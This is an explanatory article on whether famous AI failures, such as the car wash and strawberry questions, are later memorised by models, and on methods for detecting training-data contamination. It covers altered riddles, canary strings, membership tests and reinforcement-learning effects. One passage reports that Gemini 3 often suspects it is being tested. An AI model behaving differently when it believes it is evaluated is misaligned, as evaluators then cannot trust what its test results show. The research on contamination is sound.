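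Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question of the car wash type in CORE-100 correctly, but avoided 44.5% of the traps in SaliTrap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in CORE-100, avoided 14.4%. The difference in format explains some of this, because CORE-100 offers two options, one right and one wrong, while SaliTrap requires the model to reject the request. Even so, a model can answer the car wash question without having seen it and still be poor at noticing unstated conditions in general.

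SaliTrap also has the weakness that Li and colleagues found in ordinary tests. Every request in it contains a trap, so the benchmark cannot show whether a high-scoring model would also object to reasonable requests.

Models can usually state the facts that they fail to use. In some replies, a model noticed the problem but still went along with the request. Wu and colleagues retested such cases from four models, either pointing out the trap or asking only about the underlying fact, and more than 90% of the new replies were correct. A post explaining that the car has to be at the car wash therefore gives a model little new information. To improve on such questions, a model has to learn to check for requirements like this before it answers, and repeating one example is unlikely to teach that.

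### Retests after the publicity

The blogger Christopher Horrocks has repeated the test on consumer chatbots since March. His version begins "My car is dirty" and puts the car wash 100 feet away. According to The Carwash Test's *Methodology*, he asks once in a new chat, gives no feedback, and deletes the chat afterward so it is less likely to influence later answers. Roughly half of the systems failed in the first round, which he described in *The Carwash Test*.

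On May 3, Horrocks ran 51 more tests, and *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports 30 correct answers and 21 wrong ones. Danilevsky's statement to IBM that readers could no longer reproduce the failure was therefore at best too broad. Five days before these tests, ChatGPT's X account had announced that ChatGPT could solve the question. Horrocks found that this depended on the settings. With "thinking" (extra reasoning before the answer) off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in exactly the same words. This suggests that ChatGPT handled the question the same way whichever model the user picked, so these should probably not count as four separate failures. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 were right.

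Some systems' results changed between rounds. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after an update. In May it still described the question as a riddle, but this time it kept to the right answer. Mistral's chatbot got worse, answering correctly in two of three modes in March and in none in May, after Mistral had replaced the model behind it. If the new model's training data included the famous question, that was not enough to make it pass.

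Horrocks doesn't claim to know why DeepSeek's answer changed. He also can't rule out that exposure to the question helped the Claude models, which did well. For Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff was in January, any exposure probably came in post-training. Most of his results come from one answer per setting. Six of the 11 models that passed Opper's first run failed at least once when Wunderlich repeated the question, so a single change from wrong to right may be luck.

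Answers can vary a lot without a new model, as GPT-5.2's did. It was wrong in all ten of Opper's runs in February. Opper's *I want to wash my car* reports that it chose "drive" in a later poll on AI Roundtable, a site where Opper puts visitors' questions to several models. Horrocks also got "drive" from it through Microsoft's Copilot with thinking switched off, although the same model in ChatGPT recommended walking. For Copilot, he had added an instruction not to search the web or the user's files, which may have affected the answer. OpenAI could have updated GPT-5.2 in the meantime, but the differences in setup may be enough to explain the change.

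GPT-5.4's answers fit premise 3. It chose "drive" in a separate poll with the original wording, also titled *I want to wash my car*. When someone reworded the question and made the trip a five-minute walk, it recommended walking, while the other three models in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* said to take the car. A model that had learned only the famous version would answer this way, but a model that answers at random could too, and one reply to each wording isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

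The clearest case of leakage involves web search, where articles about the failure became a source of the answer. In February, Sonar Pro was right in four of ten runs, and its correct answers relied on the argument about calories. In the later poll with the original wording, it explained that the car has to be at the car wash, mentioned that most AI models fail "this 'car wash test'", and cited web pages. In another Opper poll, one reply defended its choice by noting that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test.

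Leakage through training is much harder to establish. No developer has published the training data of a model that used to fail the question and now passes, so nobody outside can check whether the question was in it. Nobody seems to have published a retest on the models released since August 2026, such as the GPT-6 series, either. They would probably pass, given how well the best of them did on Google DeepMind's new questions based on viral failures, but a pass on the original question alone would not show whether a model had learned the answer in training or worked it out. Distinguishing the two would take repeated runs of the original question, the gift card version and less familiar errands, on models from before and after February 2026. If the newer models did better only on the original question, that would be good evidence that they had learned its answer. If they did better on all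 of the questions, they would probably have gained at least some of the skill being tested.

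## When a memorised answer is given to a changed question

A model that answers a famous question correctly could be remembering the answer or working it out. One way to tell which is to change the question so that the famous answer is wrong. If the model still gives that answer, it is probably relying on memory.

In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. For *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues rewrote the riddle to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where some of the researchers work.

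The researchers also changed a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the new version the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai doesn't say how many models made either mistake, or how often.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic of such tests. If a small edit changes a question's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, but a model that has memorised the original answer may repeat it. If the question is reworded without changing its meaning, the reasoning model should give the same answer, while the memorising model may no longer recognise the question and may answer differently.

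A wrong answer of this kind doesn't prove that the model memorised that particular question. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which tests models on altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, warns that an answer contradicting the changed text could come from the memorised solution, a more general pattern, or both. For example, a model that gets a changed version of the surgeon riddle wrong might have learned the original, or just that riddles about surgeons and sons tend to have surprising answers.

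### A drifting boat

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, give an example of a model reciting a whole method. In the original problem, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for 8 hours in a current of 3 km/h. How long does it take to return? The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 both this problem and a version with "traveling" changed to "drifting", so that only the current moves the boat downstream.

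| | Original question | Changed question | o1's answer to the changed question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed downstream | 15 + 3 = 18 km/h | 3 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Distance | 18 × 8 = 144 km | 3 × 8 = 24 km | 144 km |
| Speed upstream | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h | 12 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Time to return | 12 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |

o1 did all the arithmetic correctly but solved the wrong problem. It made the same mistake when the question described the boat as "floating". When the question used both words together, its answer reflected the difference.

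The boat question comes from a Chinese benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems, mostly at elementary school level. In each pair, a small edit to a familiar problem makes the usual solution wrong. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The score for o1 fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. The average drop was 52 percentage points.

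Not every recited answer in the study is clearly wrong. In one classic puzzle, four people who take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim a river share a swim ring that holds two. They can all get across in 17 minutes if someone keeps bringing the ring back. In the changed version, only the slowest person needs the ring, so everybody can cross at once in 10 minutes. Even with the original puzzle and its solution in the prompt as an example, o1 had somebody carry the ring back. Yan and colleagues treat this as a failure, but they asked how everyone could cross within 17 minutes, which the old plan still achieves.

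### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. For comparison, 100 people at Princeton University each answered six of them. The researchers also tested the models' memory by giving them the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The table shows results for four of the models.

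| | Riddles completed almost word for word | Originals correct | Changed versions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models did much better on the original riddles, and people did much better on the changed ones. Treating the changed riddles as trick questions caused 90.8% of the models' errors on them.

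The memory test connects these errors to exposure. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the changed version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the changed version by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%. This effect is fairly small compared with the 34-point gap between the two kinds of riddle. Models probably also learn from thousands of riddles that this style of question has a trick answer, and apply that pattern to riddles they haven't memorised.

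The wording may encourage this habit. Many of the changed riddles still end with "How is this possible?", including one about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. But people who saw the same wording looked for a trick only 11.6% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved most of the changed versions. A model that has memorised a riddle can therefore still solve a changed version of it. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, but they mention switching it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini's default settings include some thinking, that could account for part of its lead.

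### Chameleons and other easy puzzles

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made similar changes to 97 well-known logic puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color?

They can't. For all the chameleons to be one color, the other two counts would both have to be zero, and therefore equal. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so no two counts can ever be equal.

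The researchers changed 13 to 15, which made the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons equal. Those chameleons can now pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but it reached that answer by working through the argument about multiples of 3 and finding that the argument no longer ruled the result out. It never described the pairing. Checking only the final answer would not reveal this recitation.

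People therefore read the models' working as well, and found that o1 had carried over assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of its 97 answers. In 22 of these, it gave the old solution almost unchanged and got the new puzzle wrong.

For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a third version, with the same easy logic in a new setting. The chameleons became soccer fans who change teams when they meet. Five of the nine models scored as follows:

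| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better in the new setting, so the models could often follow the easy logic, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle had contributed to their errors.

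Newer models were better at the easy versions. On the full set of 97, GPT-4o solved 19.6% and o3 solved 74.2%. Across the ten models tested on the full set, the gap between scores on the originals and the easy versions ranged from 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 13 for o3. (The researchers' text gives a range of 54 to 9 points, which doesn't match their table.) Progress since then has been uneven, as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in 2026, had the largest drop in Fascendini and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

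### Five-legged dogs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed familiar pictures. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra leg to dogs and birds, then asked models to count the stripes or legs. They made similar changes to flags, chess pieces, game boards and optical illusions.

The five models tested, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers were the familiar number. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

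The models' difficulty detecting small details explains some of this. Accuracy on car logos, which are small in the photographs, was below 1%, compared with 18% on shoe logos. But a simple classifier reading the output of the models' image-processing component detected the extra leg about 95% of the time, so the information was available. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognize, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognizing the subject leads the models to give the familiar number.

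One part of the experiment shows that a model can miss a change without having memorised the original. The researchers drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell. These grids had never been on the internet, but the models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time and often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. The rest of a picture can therefore mislead a model about the part that changed. The opening lines of a riddle could have the same effect by suggesting a certain ending.

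The newest models are still weak on pictures, and most of their errors in Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* were on visual tasks.

### Typing errors and human mistakes

A model may detect the change but treat it as a typing error. Someone who asks about a cowboy and a horse probably wants the famous riddle, so a helpful assistant might answer that riddle instead of the question as written.

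Yan and colleagues tested whether models were treating the changes as typing errors by telling them that the problems contained no errors and that they should answer exactly what was written. This raised o1's score on the changed problems from 29.9% to 41.0% and GPT-4.5's from 26.6% to 37.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. The average drop in score from the original problems to the changed ones shrank from 52 points to 47. Assumed typing errors may explain some of the failures, but apparently only a small share. The instruction could also have helped by making the models read more carefully.

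It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, because the model became pedantic. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, it replied that "fair" was undefined.

Giving the model an example helped more in some cases. Of the changed problems, 32 had no solution, and GPT-4.5 recognized this only 13% of the time. With the same instruction and another unsolvable problem as an example, it did so 58% of the time. GPT-4.5 evidently could recognize many unsolvable problems but by default treated problems as solvable. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3% to 11%.

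The soccer fans example in Malek and colleagues' study can't settle whether models are assuming typing errors, because a model that did so would also do better in a new setting, where there is no famous puzzle to restore. The altered pictures are better evidence because an extra leg on a dog can't be a typing error. Vo and colleagues asked directly how many legs the animal had, and telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped. The changed transfusion case is also hard to explain as a typing error, since someone who meant that the parents refused is unlikely to write that they consented.

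A model that assumes the changed question contains a typing error must know the original to restore it. The typo objection is therefore consistent with the model having learned the famous question. It only casts doubt on the further claim that the model couldn't have solved the changed version.

People also misread altered questions. Psychologists described the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit, long before language models existed. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses medical questions designed to trigger the same habit in models. In one question, an abnormal brain-wave reading led GPT-4o to consider bleeding inside the skull, even though the patient had no brain.

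People scored 80.5% on Fascendini and colleagues' changed riddles and seem to resist this habit much better than models do, but the comparison isn't quite fair. People solved only about half of the original riddles, so most of them probably didn't know the answers. The researchers also excluded the few responses from people who said they already knew a riddle. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might well say "the horse is called Sunday" without listening to the end. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles before giving them the changed ones.

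People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' picture questions, still far above the models' average of 17%. Most people know that dogs have four legs, so this comparison doesn't have the same problem.

### Altered tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a common test of it, a bag labeled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, and the person being tested has to say what someone who has only read the label thinks is inside. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children.

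In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman responded by making small changes to Kosinski's examples. In one, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. An OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family had passed the originals but failed the changed versions. GPT-4 later matched people on standard false-belief tests, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model's training data probably included them.

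Memorisation may not be the main reason models fail the transparent-bag story. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed this kind of story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that doesn't make this inference would get the changed version wrong even if it had never seen the original.

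de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the test on newer models and found that those trained to reason before answering coped better with such changes. They think these models find the right solution more reliably, without having gained a new way of reasoning about minds. Most of their comparisons are between different models, because Claude was the only one whose thinking they could switch off completely.

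de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for this retest because Ullman's were freely available and newer models might have trained on them. An altered question stops being a good check on memory once it has been published with its answer.

### How far this applies to AI's own famous failures

Most of these studies use material that was famous long before chatbots. Riddles have spread through books, homework and websites for decades or longer, in many slightly different wordings, which makes them close to ideal for memorization. The strawberry question has been spreading for only about two years, and the car wash question for less than one.

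Fascendini and colleagues' memory test suggests that a question's exposure matters more than its age. All nine models could complete the riddle whose answer is an echo ("I speak without a mouth and hear without ears"), but no model could complete some of the others. A failure that millions of people shared might be as well memorized as the echo riddle, especially if a developer also used it in post-training. A failure that only a few people noticed is more like the riddles that no model could complete.

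A model is probably less likely to learn to look for tricks from famous AI failures than from riddles. Thousands of riddles share a style, so a model can learn to expect a trick whenever it sees that style. Questions that became famous because AI failed them have little in common, and many have an ordinary answer. A model that has memorised the answer "three" for the number of r's in "strawberry" has not learned a general rule for counting letters, though it may wrongly answer "three" to other letter-counting questions.

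GPT-5 Chat may have been repeating the famous answer to how many r's are in "strawberry" when it counted three b's in "blueberry". This is the clearest sign of a famous answer being given to the wrong question. GPT-5.5's mistake with "cranberry" was different, since "three" would have been correct. Li and colleagues' paired questions about errands showed no sign that models had learned to say "drive" by habit. It is well established that models recite memorised answers to old riddles, but only one of these three cases shows something similar for questions that became famous because AI got them wrong.

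The surgeon riddle is old, but the version in which the surgeon is plainly the father is interesting mainly because chatbots get it wrong. If people share that version with an explanation of the mistake, later models can learn its answer too. A model that correctly says "the father" might then be reciting that answer, and a researcher would have to change the riddle again to find out.

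## Ways of detecting that a model has seen the question

An altered question can reveal that a model is reciting an answer, but a model that gets the altered question right may still have memorized the original. Researchers have more direct ways of checking whether a question was in a model's training data, but they developed most of them for benchmarks, which contain hundreds of questions with fixed wording. A viral failure is harder to check because it is one short question that thousands of people have worded differently, and because the companies whose models matter most keep their training data secret.

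### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for the question. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can count how often any exact phrase appears in more than a trillion tokens, in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A program can count how often a phrase occurs in a huge dataset by using a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The word "banana", for example, has six endings, which sort as "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two that begin with "an" are next to each other, so "an" occurs twice. Because matching entries are always adjacent, the program only has to find the first and last ones. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

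In a paper published in January 2024, months before the strawberry screenshots of that August, researchers indexed four public datasets with about 5 trillion tokens in total. Searching them could therefore show how rare the question was before it became famous, but not how many copies later models saw.

An exact search also finds only one wording at a time, so a search for "how many r's are in strawberry" misses "number of Rs in strawberry". Infini-gram can partly solve this by finding documents that contain "strawberry" together with any of several other phrases, but someone still has to think of those phrases.

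Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used an extended version of infini-gram to trace a model's replies back to its training data. Their program covers three OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data it trains them on. For one of these models, that means 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents. The program works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word anywhere in the training data.
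2. It keeps the rarest ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. To judge rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how well they match the user's question and the reply. For this it uses BM25, the same formula that Emami and colleagues used for Winograd sentences.

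The program takes about 4.5 seconds to process a typical reply. In one case, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 math competition, and the program found a line of its working, C(10, 4) = 210, word for word in the post-training data. But many solutions to many problems would contain that line, so the match doesn't show that the model copied anything. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a reply. A match for "There are three r's in strawberry" would be just as inconclusive, because a model that had counted the letters would write the same sentence.

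Rewording can also make the program fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code after changing the names in it. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the program scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. On seven-token snippets, it beat the rival because such short snippets rarely contained a changed name. A short viral question may therefore be easier to trace than a long one if people repeat its central phrase exactly.

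To find reworded copies, a search has to compare meanings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3, a later model from the same institute, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They turned each text into an embedding that represents its meaning, then looked for training texts whose embeddings were close to those of benchmark questions. For programming problems, they used another model to check whether the closest pairs were the same problem. They searched all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and still found equivalents of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark.

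A search of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. The model's developers had used ZebraLogic to evaluate it and had tried to keep test questions out of its training. Developers can therefore train on a test without meaning to, and a search of open data can detect it.

The same search would work for the strawberry question, but nobody seems to have published a count for it, or for the car wash question, in any open collection of web pages or chats. A count would apply directly only to models trained on that collection. A large one would also be evidence that the question had reached GPT-6 or Claude, since crawlers visit many of the same pages, but it wouldn't show how many copies were left after OpenAI and Anthropic filtered their data.

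### Asking a model to recite the question

When a model's training data is secret, a tester can give the model the start of a text and see whether it continues word for word. Fascendini and colleagues did this with riddles. The method works less well with the strawberry question, which is too short to leave much for the model to recite.

A better prompt might be "How many r's are in the word", which leaves the model to supply the next word. A model that had never seen the question would have little reason to choose "strawberry" over thousands of other words. A tester could check this by giving the same prompt to a model pretrained before 2024. The prompt would work on a commercial chatbot, and differences in how people worded their posts wouldn't matter much. But a completion of "strawberry" would show only that the model had seen the question, not that it had memorized the answer. A model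 that chose another word might still have learned the answer, because exposure can change a model's answer without leaving text it can recite.

Some benchmark creators add a canary string to their files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes this as a unique sequence of characters that testers can use to check whether a model trained on a document. The best-known one belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Developers are supposed to remove any document that contains the string from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string without searching the web, at least one such document must have remained, because a model could not guess a long random string.

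Several well-known models can reproduce the canary string. An online post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, lists GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* treats Gemini's ability to output the string as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

A model can learn the BIG-bench canary string without seeing any of the benchmark's questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing AI. Recalling the tasks themselves is better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test of 19 benchmark tasks in which GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for several, including simple arithmetic and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles.

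According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Google filters its data by searching for the text of benchmark questions rather than for the canary string. The post argues that this misses some material, such as ornithologists discussing the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method should catch that discussion with or without a canary, and called the method stronger than filtering by canary.

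This dispute is relevant to viral failures because posts about them are also discussions of a question. Google's method could remove many posts about the strawberry question, but only if Google put that question on its list. A canary string wouldn't help, because people who share funny screenshots don't add one. Even for benchmarks, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and choose to act on them.

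### Statistical tests

A language model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of a text after training on it, so researchers have designed membership tests that flag texts the model predicts suspiciously well.

Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed one of the best known, Min-K% Prob, in 2023. Most sentences contain many predictable words, even if the model has never seen them, but an unfamiliar sentence usually has a few surprising ones too. Min-K% Prob therefore ignores the easy tokens. For a text *x*, let *E* be the K% of its tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The score is their average log probability:

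Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) × Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens *x*ᵢ in *E*

Here |*E*| is the number of tokens in *E*, and a score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text. For a question with ten tokens and a K of 20, *E* contains two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (−3.91 − 3.00) / 2, or about −3.5. If training on the question raised those probabilities to 0.5 and 0.6, the score would be about −0.6.

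With a question this short, the score depends on just two tokens. A tester needs similar questions the model hasn't seen, to know what an ordinary score is. The tester also needs the token probabilities, which companies generally don't reveal for text a user supplies.

Repetition makes it easier to detect that a text was in the training data. Shilov and colleagues found this with passages that a model had seen ten times, and a viral question has far more copies than that. But their passages were much longer than a viral question, and the researchers had made them up, so they knew the model couldn't have learned them anywhere else.

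In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* explains that the test relies on models' tendency to memorize the order of examples in a dataset. If the order has no meaning, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then repeats the calculation for many shuffled orders. If the published order is more probable than almost all of the shuffled ones, the model has very likely seen the file.

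This test has the advantage that the tester can calculate the risk of a false alarm. With *n* questions there are *n*! possible orders, so a model that hasn't seen them has a 1/*n*! chance of assigning the published order the highest probability by luck. That is 1 in 720 for six questions and 1 in 6 for three. A single question has only one order, so the test can't show whether a model has seen the strawberry question. Collecting a hundred viral failures into a list wouldn't help, because people didn't post them in any particular order.

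### Reinforcement learning can hide the traces

Developers now train many models with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's answers to questions and training makes the successful ones more likely. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training hides contamination that occurred at an earlier stage.

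Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, on clean material plus half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. They then tested whether ten detection methods could distinguish these questions from the unseen half. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on clean questions |
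| --- | --- | --- |
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% |

Loss uses the average log probability of all the tokens, and Max-K% uses only the most probable ones. LiRA did best, but it assumes the tester knows what kind of data the developer used. Two methods that examine a model's output, including a completion test, were close to guessing from the start, at 53% and 56%.

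The model hadn't simply forgotten the questions. After reinforcement learning, it still scored about 7 points higher on the benchmarks than a model fine-tuned only on clean material. What had changed was the gap that most of the detection methods rely on:

gap = average of −log p for unseen questions − average of −log p for seen questions

These methods used the probabilities of the model's own answers, since outsiders rarely have the worked answers it trained on. Wang and colleagues trace the effect mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far unusual answers can change the model in one step. With clipping, the probability of correct answers rose faster for unseen questions than for seen ones, and the gap narrowed. When the researchers removed clipping, the Loss method still scored about 73% after reinforcement learning.

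A developer can also contaminate a model at the end of training in a way that is hard to detect. Wang and colleagues took four models that had already learned to reason and fine-tuned them only on benchmark questions with worked answers. Average scores rose by about 3 to 12 points, but most detection methods did about as well as guessing, and even LiRA averaged only about 60%. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the questions they had seen no longer stood out.

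In that situation, the model may have learned a general skill as well as particular answers. If a developer trained a model to count letters in thousands of words, "strawberry" would probably look no more familiar to the model than "cranberry", so a membership test would find nothing. But premise 3 would then be false too.

Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that Min-K% Prob and similar tests should fail to detect it, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and doesn't teach the model to predict a given text. In their experiments, these tests did little better than guessing.

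They propose a different test, called Self-Critique. The tester asks a model to solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. If the model had practiced the problem during reinforcement learning, it tends to stay on the same path. To measure this, the researchers calculate the model's uncertainty at each token, known as entropy:

*H* = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*), summed over every possible next token *v*

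The entropy of the model's next-token prediction is 0 if the model is certain of the token and about 0.69 if it is evenly split between two. Measuring entropy at each token gives a sequence of numbers for each of the two solutions. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, which measures how closely their patterns match, multiplied by the length of the shorter solution divided by that of the longer. A high score suggests contamination. Tao and colleagues report improvements of up to 30% over earlier methods on math and logic problems.

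Self-Critique would probably work badly on the strawberry question. There is only one obvious way to count the letters in a word, so a model might repeat its steps whether or not it had practiced on that word. A tester would have to compare the score for "strawberry" with the scores for many other words. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for contamination from reinforcement learning in the activity of a model's internal layers. It reports better results than methods that use only the model's output, but outsiders can't examine the layers of a commercial model.

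It isn't clear how much including test questions in reinforcement learning inflates a score. Wang and colleagues found that adding them at this stage raised scores no more than adding clean questions did. Spiesberger and colleagues think the ZebraLogic copies probably explain why Olmo 3's score on that benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Both may be right, since Wang and colleagues' training runs were short.

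### Models that recognize the question

A model's answer may identify the question as a known test. In April 2026, the TechRadar editor who tried "cranberry" on ChatGPT also asked four chatbots about the car wash. ChatGPT and Claude recommended walking, while Gemini and xAI's Grok pointed out that the car had to be there. Grok added that the question had become "a popular test for whether someone (or an AI) grasps the actual goal" and described the usual wrong answer, that walking is healthier or greener.

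These details make it very likely that Grok had access to text about the question. It could have learned them in training or found them through a web search, and TechRadar doesn't say whether search was on.

It is unclear where Grok's April answer came from. Grok-4 already chose "drive" every time in Wunderlich's February test, so a Grok model could answer correctly without the publicity. By April, Grok may have both recognized the question and worked out the answer.

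Vaguer remarks are weaker evidence. When Horrocks tested DeepSeek R1, it called the car wash question a riddle, which anyone might guess from the wording. Some models also suspect a test when there isn't one, and *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 frequently does this. A tester can check for this by also giving the model a newly invented puzzle. If the model calls that one a famous test too, its remark about the car wash question is very weak evidence that it has seen the question.

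If a model doesn't mention that a question is famous, a tester learns almost nothing about whether the model has seen it, because the model can give the answer without mentioning this.

### Pelicans on bicycles

A tester can also compare a model's performance on the famous task with its performance on similar tasks that aren't famous. The blueberry and cranberry tests did this for letter counting. The most careful published example concerns Willison's pelicans.

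In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (October 2024), Willison asked 16 models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code that describes lines and shapes, so a model that produces only text can make one. Willison chose the subject partly because he was fairly sure that no such file was online for models to train on. As he repeated the test on new models and it became famous, people kept asking how he knew that AI companies weren't training for it.

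In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) wrote that labs that did so would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would make the training obvious. He added that even the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, so any such training wasn't going well. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing here means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its results on a particular task.

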